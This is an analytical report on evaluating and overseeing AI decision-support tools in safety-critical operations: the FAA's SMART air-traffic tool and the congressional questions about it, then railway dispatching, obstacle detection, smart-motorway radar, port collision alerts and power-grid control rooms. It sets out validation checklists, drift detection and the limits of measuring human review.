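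On 13 October, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they wanted the GAO to examine the FAA's safety risk management, performance measures and deployment strategy. They feared that SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Language models are known to invent facts, but statistical forecasts go wrong in other ways, so the strength of the second concern depends on which models SMART uses. The other group of lawmakers had asked that question four days earlier.

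BigGo Finance reports that the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, says the FAA did not consult it on design, testing or implementation. Beyer says the same but does not name his source. Both reports are second-hand, and the FAA could settle the point by publishing whom it consulted and when.

When the FAA announced the contract, Chris Sununu, who heads the trade group Airlines for America, called SMART "an encouraging step forward" and said that airlines were coordinating closely with the agency. BigGo Finance reports that the chief executives of Delta and American also support the tool, but that airlines had warned that an abrupt transition could cause unnecessary cancellations. Airlines stand to gain from fewer delays, so their warning deserves more weight than their praise.

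In reply, the FAA has mostly explained who makes the decisions. It says that its staff review every recommendation, that local leaders can decline any of them, and that SMART cannot replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* also cites an email in which the agency said it was still testing SMART, training employees and assessing the programme. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that a human would always manage US airspace. These statements do not show how often the forecasts are right or what local managers learned before they had to judge one.

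Pope noted that the announcement on 10 November left the lawmakers' questions about testing and training unanswered. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that two weeks later, 24 House Democrats wrote that they still had no substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated the system. They asked for the validation data and the safeguards against outages by 30 November, and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace. The critics belong to the opposition party and have a political interest in the dispute, but the FAA could answer much of their criticism by releasing a signed safety assessment, which is an ordinary document.

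### A shutdown three days later

On 13 November, three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours because of a telecommunications failure. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in ageing equipment, though the investigation was still open that evening. Ryan's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports Duffy's argument that SMART could not have been responsible because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process radar and flight data for approach and en-route controllers.

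That is a good reason to believe that SMART did not cause the failure. The separation also limits the harm from a fault in SMART, since controllers would keep their radar screens. But a failure like this one could make SMART's forecasts unreliable. Radar data became inconsistent, more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and airlines had diverted at least 827 flights by 7:05 p.m. A model trained on ordinary afternoons would have had little basis for forecasting the hours that followed. Staff need a rule for when to stop using the forecasts after such a disruption and when to start again.

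### Steps before and during introduction

Other buyers can use the lawmakers' questions as a checklist. The table lists what an organisation should have at each step and gives example conditions for holding back.

| Step | What should exist | When to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Safety sign-off | A signed assessment that names the version, its uses and the remaining risks | The launch date is fixed and the assessment is unfinished |
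| Staff consultation | A list of staff objections, each with a change or a reason for making none | Controllers at the first site have not seen the tool |
| Training | Every decision-maker has judged both good and bad recommendations | Staff can operate the screen but can't say when to reject advice |
| Staged use | A few unlike sites, after a period in shadow mode | The next site has weather or traffic that no earlier site had |
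| Fallback | A written method for working without the tool, with a traffic limit | Staff have not practised it in the past six months |
| Stopping criteria | Numerical limits, and a named person who can halt use | Only the project's own manager can halt it |

Consultation can uncover faults that engineers cannot see. For example, the software in the Maastricht experiment on sharing flights lacked a local agreement on Amsterdam arrivals. One of the centre's controllers could probably have pointed this out before the experiment.

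Choosing the size of each stage is harder. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 1,000 recommendations, an organisation needs about 3,000 recommendations. One centre producing 3.6 reroutes a day would take more than two years to reach that number. If each of the 22 centres produced as many, it would take 38 days. This is the best argument for expanding quickly, but any problem that the wider rollout reveals will by then affect the whole country. Three or four centres with different weather would be a sensible compromise, provided that the rollout stays at that stage through a summer and a winter.

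Stopping criteria should include single events as well as averages. One accepted recommendation that pushes a sector well above its traffic limit without warning is enough reason to pause the tool at that site. The person who decides whether to stop should not also be responsible for reducing delays, because the evidence for stopping will often appear on a day when the tool is saving time.

### Detecting drift

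Drift is a change in the data or the operation that makes a trained model perform differently from how it did in testing. An airline might change its schedule, a runway might close for a year, or a weather supplier might switch from knots to metres per second. A simple check for implausible values should catch the change of units. A change in working methods is harder to spot. If controllers start spacing arrivals more closely, the same number of flights causes less congestion, but every input still looks normal.

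The operator therefore has to compare forecasts with what happened. This is much easier for a flow tool than for a runway alert, because each forecast can be checked within hours. Suppose staff check 200 forecasts a week and normally find ten (5%) badly wrong. They could set an alarm for any week with 20 or more, which would go off by chance about once in seven years. On average, the alarm would go off after about two weeks if the error rate doubled to 10%, but after about 14 weeks if it rose only to 7%.

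Staff can detect the smaller change sooner by keeping a running total. Each week, they add the number of bad forecasts and subtract 12, but never let the total drop below zero. The total tends to fall by two a week at the normal rate, so it stays near zero, but it tends to rise by two a week at 7%. An alarm set at 12 would detect that rise in six or seven weeks on average, with false alarms about as rare as before. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one storm can cause a dozen bad forecasts at once, so an organisation should set its limits from its own records.

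Acting on the advice makes forecasts harder to score. As with go-around predictions, a predicted jam that never happens may have been a false alarm or a jam that managers prevented. If SMART predicts 100 jams, 80 of which would occur if nobody acted, and managers prevent 60 of those, the record will contain only 20 jams. The tool then seems to have been right 20% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. If a developer retrained the model on that record, it would predict less congestion and stop giving some warnings that had been working.

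The log must show whether anyone acted on each forecast. Staff probably ignored the forecasts they doubted, so scoring only those would give a biased sample. Randomly choosing a small share of forecasts to ignore, where the risk is low, gives a fairer sample but causes some avoidable delay.

### Outages, near misses and updates

An obvious outage is easier to handle than a failed connection that leaves an hour-old forecast on the screen. Each forecast should show the age of its oldest important input, and disappear when that input gets too old. Staff also need regular shifts without the tool, to test the fallback and stay practised at planning by hand. The FAA will need these shifts more once its command centre depends on FMDS, because the older tools may no longer be available.

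For a planning tool, a near miss might be an accepted recommendation that takes a sector above its limit, even if the controller copes. Such events are far more common than accidents, so they give earlier warning. Software can count some of them from traffic records, but the organisation learns of others only if staff report them. If 40 occur each year and staff report half, it learns of 20. If staff then become afraid and report only one in ten, it learns of four, and a manager could mistake the fall for an 80% improvement. The reported retaliation at the FAA therefore matters for safety data as well as for employment, and the agency should investigate whether it happened.

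Reviewers should compare the old and updated versions on the same recorded cases. Suppose the old version gives the right advice in 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 960. The new version may have corrected 40 old errors and introduced 30 new ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. The new version still made those 30 errors, and they will surprise staff who have learned where the old version goes wrong. Reviewers should examine each of the 30 cases before approving the update.

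The supplier of a cloud-based tool could in principle change the software at every centre overnight. The contract should require notice and approval before any update, allow the operator to return to the previous version within minutes, and require each update to start at one or two sites. Every log entry should record the software version, so that the effects of an update can be distinguished from those of other factors, such as the weather.

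### Why acceptance rates mislead

How often staff accept the tool's advice is a poor measure of human review, because a high rate might mean either that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. In an invented example, SMART makes 500 recommendations, 490 sound and 10 unsound.

| Reviewer | Sound advice accepted | Unsound advice accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 490 | 0 | 98% |
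| Accepts everything | 490 | 10 | 100% |
| Rejects ten sound recommendations and no unsound ones | 480 | 10 | 98% |
| Cautious | 441 | 1 | 88% |

The acceptance rates of the perfect reviewer and the rubber-stamper differ by only two percentage points. A reviewer who rejects ten sound recommendations instead of the ten unsound ones has the same rate as the perfect reviewer. The cautious reviewer catches nine of the ten unsound recommendations but has the lowest rate, which a manager who wants staff to use the new tool more might see as a problem.

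The acceptance rate is even less informative when recommendations pass through several reviewers. If the specialists in Washington remove eight of the ten unsound recommendations, 492 go on to local managers. A perfect local manager accepts 490 of them, or 99.6%, and one who approves everything unread accepts 100%. The log therefore has to record the decision at every stage, including advice that the specialists stopped. The lawmakers asked the FAA whether it records acceptances and overrides in its National Traffic Management Log or a similar system.

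Somebody must also work out afterwards which advice was unsound and record it in the log. Checking only the rejected recommendations would miss any unsound advice that staff accepted without scrutiny. If staff accepted all 500, a random check of 50 would have about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten unsound ones. Finding at least one with 95% confidence takes about 130 checks. Reviewers can find unsound advice with less work if they also examine every case in which traffic exceeded a limit or the forecast was badly wrong. Planted errors could provide another measure, with the same precautions as for other inserted test items.

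A sound recommendation can still turn out badly, for instance when a storm changes direction after the decision. Reviewers should therefore judge a recommendation by the information available at the time, without knowing whether the manager accepted it or what happened afterwards. This requires the system to save the forecast and its inputs as they stood when the recommendation appeared on the screen.

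## Applying the method to railways, roads, ports and power grids

Much of the specification for a runway tool would also suit a rail, motorway, port or grid control room. Buyers still have to define the event by what sensors can observe, state the operational domain, ensure operators can see when the system cannot predict, and test how staff cope with a first unannounced failure. The numbers and fallbacks have to change because they depend on how long the operator has to act, whether stopping everything makes the situation safe, what the sensors cover, and whether anything independent of the software limits the harm from bad advice.

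### Railways

The independent protection on a railway is the interlocking, equipment that ties the signals to the points (the movable rails that send a train one way or another). Suppose a dispatching aid recommends sending an express through platform 3 while a freight train is standing there, and the signaller requests the route. Before the signal can clear, the interlocking checks that the track is empty, that the points are locked in the right position, and that nobody has set a conflicting route. Because the freight train is on the track, the signal stays red, and the bad advice causes only a delay. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, conclude that rescheduling decisions cannot create a dangerous situation, because signalling is independent of the people and software making those decisions.

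This protection weakens when the equipment fails. If a faulty detector shows an empty track as occupied, the signaller may have to authorise drivers to pass the red signal, after checking by hand what the interlocking would normally check. During this degraded working, only the staff's own checks can prevent a wrong recommendation from endangering a train. A specification should therefore require the aid to withdraw any recommendation that would send a train through the affected section.

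DB InfraGO, which manages most of Germany's rail network, has been piloting a dispatching aid called ADA-PMB since 2020. Dispatchers decide the order of trains over a long stretch of line, and signallers set the routes in smaller areas. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes how the program works. It takes a snapshot of trains, timetable and closed tracks, then searches for the plan with the least total delay at passengers' and freight customers' stops, allowing for train priorities. It usually looks about 20 minutes ahead. The search is limited to 60 seconds, and the program uses the result only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible. It then compares the plan with the latest train positions and recommends, for example, that one train overtake another.

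Machine learning has a small part in this. A trained model predicts likely speeds for some trains to give the search a better starting point. A poor prediction can slow the search, but the final plan must still satisfy every rule in the mathematical model. The learned part is therefore much easier to assure than a runway detector, whose errors go straight to the display. Zieger and Richta rejected a purely learned dispatcher partly because DB InfraGO must treat all train companies equally and would struggle to explain the decisions of a black-box model.

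The rules cover only the data staff have entered. If a track closure is missing, the "best" plan may use the closed track. Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* calls accurate information on maintenance and closures critical.

The pilot's results are encouraging but hard to interpret. *Automatische Dispositions-Assistenz auf Basis des Produktionsmodells Betrieb (ADA-PMB)* (Richta, 2025) analysed advice about the order in which trains should merge around Frankfurt. Staff followed the advice in 7,183 of 10,231 cases (70%). When trains ran as recommended, they gained about 100 seconds on average, but the gain varied widely between locations.

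This was not a controlled trial, and dispatchers probably follow advice more often when they have time. To use a recommendation, they had to read it in a separate window, find the trains on the main display and telephone the signaller. Zieger and Richta report that advice went unused as a result, especially in stressful situations with many conflicts. In a hypothetical case, two-thirds of the advice comes in calm traffic, and dispatchers follow 90% of it then and 30% during disruption, or 70% overall. If disrupted trains lose 2.6 minutes more than others whatever anyone does, following the advice will appear to save about 100 seconds even if it has no effect. Unless the analysis corrected for this, DB InfraGO needs a trial that randomises when dispatchers see the advice.

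In November 2025, DB InfraGO planned to put the recommendations on the main dispatching screens by December 2026 and to replace the phone calls with digital messages by the end of 2027, according to Railway Gazette International. On parts of the Munich–Lindau line, which have no separate dispatcher, the signaller already receives the recommendations directly. The signaller then both judges them and carries out the safety check, so there is no longer a second opinion.

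Germany also has a low-tech fallback in disruption plans that train companies agree in advance, which Munich's suburban network already uses. Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a group working on the reliability of German railways, wants more of these plans. It found that staff usually improvise when a line fails, and that agreeing the solution with everyone affected causes delay. Such plans would also help when a disruption takes the dispatching aid outside its operational domain.

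### Obstacles on the track and rail safety standards

Railway interlocking detects trains but usually not people or fallen trees. Trackside cameras and radar can detect these obstacles, but they help only if they warn early enough. A train travelling at 300 km/h and decelerating at 0.7 m/s² takes about two minutes and 5 kilometres to stop, so a warning that comes when the driver can already see the obstacle is far too late.

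安 (2026) reports in *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作* that 56,000 cameras along China's high-speed lines feed a platform that combines video with radar to recognise people and objects on the track. By April 2026, staff had dealt with nearly 310,000 valid alarms from the platform. This shows heavy use, but a buyer would also need to know how many alarms were false and how many intrusions the platform missed.

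European suppliers are more cautious. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the rail industry uses AI only for functions that are not safety-critical. The Chinese cameras do not necessarily contradict this, because a system can raise extra alarms without being the protection that a safety case relies on.

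Rail engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Interlocking is typically at SIL 4, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast these limits with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The two figures measure different things, but buyers can connect them if they know how often obstacles appear. If an obstacle appears at a given location once every 10,000 hours and the detector misses 1% of obstacles, it has one dangerous miss per million hours, which is in the range for SIL 1. To reach SIL 4, it would have to miss fewer than one obstacle in 10,000. By the earlier formula, showing this would take almost 30,000 independent test cases without a miss.

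Developers have no standard way to certify such a detector. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey published in October, calls this a major barrier to using neural networks in safety-critical equipment. The survey refers to the software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 has replaced. In Slovakia, for example, EN 50128 lapsed on 30 October 2026, according to ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024).

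The railway software standard EN 50716 neither recommends nor discourages AI in the architecture of software at its lowest integrity level, according to EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026). A draft amendment will add guidance, mainly on AI tools that help developers write and test software. The amendment introduces no new technical requirements, according to DIN's *Railway Applications*, so it will not create a way to certify an obstacle detector that uses machine learning. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) lists April 2027 as the amendment's publication date.

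### Roads and tunnels

Road operators can use sensors in the road surface to infer an incident from slow traffic, but a broken-down car may not cause a queue when traffic is light. Roadside radar can detect the stationary vehicle itself. Cameras can do the same, and can also recognise pedestrians, debris or smoke.

Both the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), and the trade press have published unusually detailed results for England's radar system. The radar covers motorways where traffic uses the former hard shoulder as a lane, so a car that breaks down may have nowhere to pull over.

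| Test | Stopped vehicles detected | Alerts that were false | Average time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | at least 80% | below 15% | 20 s or less |
| 2022, by region | 59.6–79.6% | 63.8–83.5% | 43–65 s in four of five regions |
| 2023, three schemes after a software fix | 91–97% | 1–10% | 5.8–9.7 s |
| 2024, 12 schemes | 86% | 6% | 12.9 s |
| 2025, all 25 schemes | 85% | 5% | 16.2 s |

In 2022 the system put obstruction warnings on road signs without waiting for an operator. In the worst region, about five alerts in six were false. The regulator warned that this could undermine drivers' and operators' confidence and cause real alerts to be missed (TransportXtra, *Safety targets being missed on smart motorways, ORR finds*). Highways Magazine's *Smart motorway failings 'simply unacceptable'* gives the detection times for 2022.

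The software fix clearly helped, but the results from the first three schemes, reported in the Office of Rail and Road's *ORR welcomes smart motorway technology improvements and will continue scrutinise*, made performance across the whole network look better than it was. The results for 2024 and 2025 come from its *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026). Testers compared alerts with 24 hours of camera footage from each scheme. In 2025 the system detected 786 of 926 stopped vehicles. It detected 88% of those 786 within 20 seconds, or about 75% of all the vehicles that stopped.

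A motorway system can keep its share of false alerts much lower than a runway system can because stopped vehicles are common. But the 5% figure covers only alerts that testers verified. In 19 of the schemes, the published counts total 3,129 alerts. Testers verified 1,037 of them and found 60 of those to be false. If one in five of the other 2,092 was false, these schemes together would miss the 15% target. The contract should therefore limit the number of unverified alerts in a test, or require testers to check a random sample of them by other means.

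Detection is also worse on some stretches of road than the national results suggest. Six schemes missed the detection target. One on the M1 has missed it three years running, and in the most recent test it detected 22 of 29 vehicles. With so few vehicles, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 90%, so the regulator has asked for longer tests.

None of the three targets measures what the operator does. After an alert, control-room staff confirm it on camera, then change the signs to lower the speed limit or close the lane. The Office of Rail and Road reports that traffic officers took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds to reach the scene in December 2025, but it does not report how long the control-room check took. If a vehicle comes along the blocked lane every three seconds, about five reach the obstruction before the average alert. If the operator then takes 30 seconds,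 ten more arrive before the signs change. The first drivers have to avoid the obstruction without a warning, and an automatic warning can do more to protect those behind them than a faster operator can.

A stopped vehicle is a hazard on a motorway, so the usual fallback is to slow traffic rather than stop it. On 2 April 2025, a national fault cut off every camera except those in two tunnels, and National Highways, the company that runs the network, lowered speeds and sent out patrols. A power cut on the M25 that June disabled the radar, cameras, signs and signals on 1.3 kilometres of road for more than 33 hours, so detection, the operator's check and driver warnings all failed together. A buyer should require separate power supplies for these three functions, or at least a way to warn drivers that does not depend on the local supply.

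Tunnels need their own tests. Headlights reflect off the walls, dirt builds up on lenses, and because the ceiling is low, a lorry can hide the car in front of it from the cameras. The operator can close the entrance, but people already inside have to get out, and in a fire a stationary queue is dangerous. The time budget has to include starting the ventilation and telling drivers to leave. The motorway figures don't measure how quickly tunnel operators take these steps.

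### Ports

Vessel traffic services (VTS) monitor ships in and around ports. Their operators give information and advice by radio, and sometimes instructions, but the ship's master remains in command. A collision-risk alert estimates how close two ships will come and when. If **r** is the position of one ship relative to the other and **v** its relative velocity, they will be closest after

*t* = −(**r** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²

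Suppose one ship heads north at 12 knots. Another, 3 nautical miles further north and 3 to the east, heads west at 10 knots. The formula gives a closest approach of about 700 metres, in 16 minutes. In open water, that may justify an alert.

The calculation assumes that neither ship turns. In a winding channel it will predict collisions between ships that are about to follow the bend, and ships in a narrow channel routinely pass much closer than 700 metres. A port can reduce these false alerts by giving the software each ship's planned route, just as an airport can improve a runway tool by giving it the controller's clearances. The software then needs a rule for ships that leave their planned route.

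An anomaly detector learns how ships usually move and flags anything different, such as a tanker slowing down where tankers normally keep going. It may therefore flag harmless movements, such as those of a dredger at work, and miss dangerous ones that are common. If most ferries cut the same corner, for example, the model will learn that cutting it is normal. The specification therefore has to define the dangerous events separately and require a count of how many the detector finds.

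Most large ships broadcast their identity and position, but many small boats do not, and a broadcast position can be wrong. Radar provides a check, although waves and rain can hide a small boat from it. The test cases should include a kayak or a fishing boat without a transmitter.

Ships also respond slowly. International manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship to travel 15 times its length while stopping from near full speed, which is 4.5 kilometres for a 300-metre ship. As a ship slows, it may lose steering, and wind or current can carry it aground. The safe response may be to keep moving, or to wait outside the channel.

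A master or pilot on board can reject bad advice and has an independent view of the traffic, which gives a port some protection. These requirements follow from how ships and alerts work, not from measurements of vessel traffic service (VTS) operators. A port therefore needs a trial with its own operators that includes a missed conflict, an incorrect alert and a busy radio channel. The trial should time each response until the ship begins to turn, because a prompt radio call doesn't help if the master misunderstands it.

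### Power grids

Operators in a power grid control room face a similar problem. They keep the current in each line below the level that would overheat it, and normally plan so that the grid could survive the loss of any one component. When a line is close to its limit, they can reroute power by switching equipment at a substation, change what power stations produce, use batteries or reduce consumption. Engineers usually work out a solution by hand and check it in a simulation. Mussi and colleagues describe an AI assistant that would recommend actions and learn from the operators' responses.

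The "last time to decide" on an action is the deadline minus the time the action takes. In an invented example, an alarm warns that an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 12 minutes. Switching at a substation takes 2 minutes, so the operator has 10 minutes to decide on it. Changing a power station's output takes 15 minutes, so it is already too late for that option when the alarm sounds. If the software needs 1 minute to find a solution and the operator needs 4 to simulate it, only 5 of those 10 minutes remain for everything else. The display should show the time left to decide on each option and remove options that are too late. The same calculation would work for a runway tool, where ordering a truck to stop and telling an airliner to go around have different deadlines.

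The grid's automatic protection works differently from interlocking. It disconnects an overloaded line whatever the assistant recommends, which protects the equipment. But the power then flows through other lines and may overload those too, so bad advice can contribute to a blackout even when every protective device works as designed. Operators also cannot treat switching everything off as a safe fallback, because that would cause the blackout they are trying to prevent.

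Mussi and colleagues developed their proposals with grid companies, railways and an air traffic service, partly in a joint workshop. They found that operators in all three fields choose between a very large number of actions with uncertain forecasts, conflicting goals and limited time, and that several organisations often have to agree. From this they derive requirements for the software:

- It should let operators explore alternatives and should check the operators' own proposals, as well as making recommendations.
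- It should show its current state and limits, and the results of earlier decisions.
- It should reduce the number of screens and tools that operators have to watch.
- If it fails, it should tell operators clearly and let them return to manual control.

Mussi and colleagues also want to make the operator a "director", who instructs the software and stays active. This fits the finding that controllers who only watched heavy traffic flagged conflicts later than those who controlled it. The article proposes a design but does not measure how operators perform with it, and Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether more transparent AI improves response times, workload or situation awareness. Exploring alternatives suits a grid engineer planning for the evening better than a tower controller.

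Developers can use existing open-source simulators of grids, trains and air traffic to find weaknesses in the software. Trials with professional operators should then deliberately make the assistant fail, which the nuclear control-room experiment did not do.

### The settings compared

| Setting | Time to act | Safe stopped state | Sensor coverage | Independent protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport runway | Seconds | Vehicles can stop; an aircraft in the air cannot | Good for aircraft; weaker for vehicles without transponders | The crew's own view; runway lights, if they have working surveillance |
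| Railway | Minutes for dispatching; about two minutes to stop a high-speed train | Usually, at the cost of delay | Nearly complete for trains; patchy for people and objects | Interlocking, except in degraded working; little against obstacles |
| Motorway or tunnel | Seconds for the first drivers; minutes for later traffic | No; a stopped vehicle is a hazard | Good on equipped stretches; power cuts and vegetation can reduce it | Drivers' own braking; automatic signs depend on the detector |
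| Port | Usually minutes | Only where a ship has room to stop and can hold its position | Good for ships that broadcast; weaker for small boats | Master and pilot, with their own view and radar |
| Power grid | Minutes to hours | No; disconnection can cause a blackout | Good for major lines; forecasts are uncertain | Automatic disconnection protects equipment but can overload other lines |
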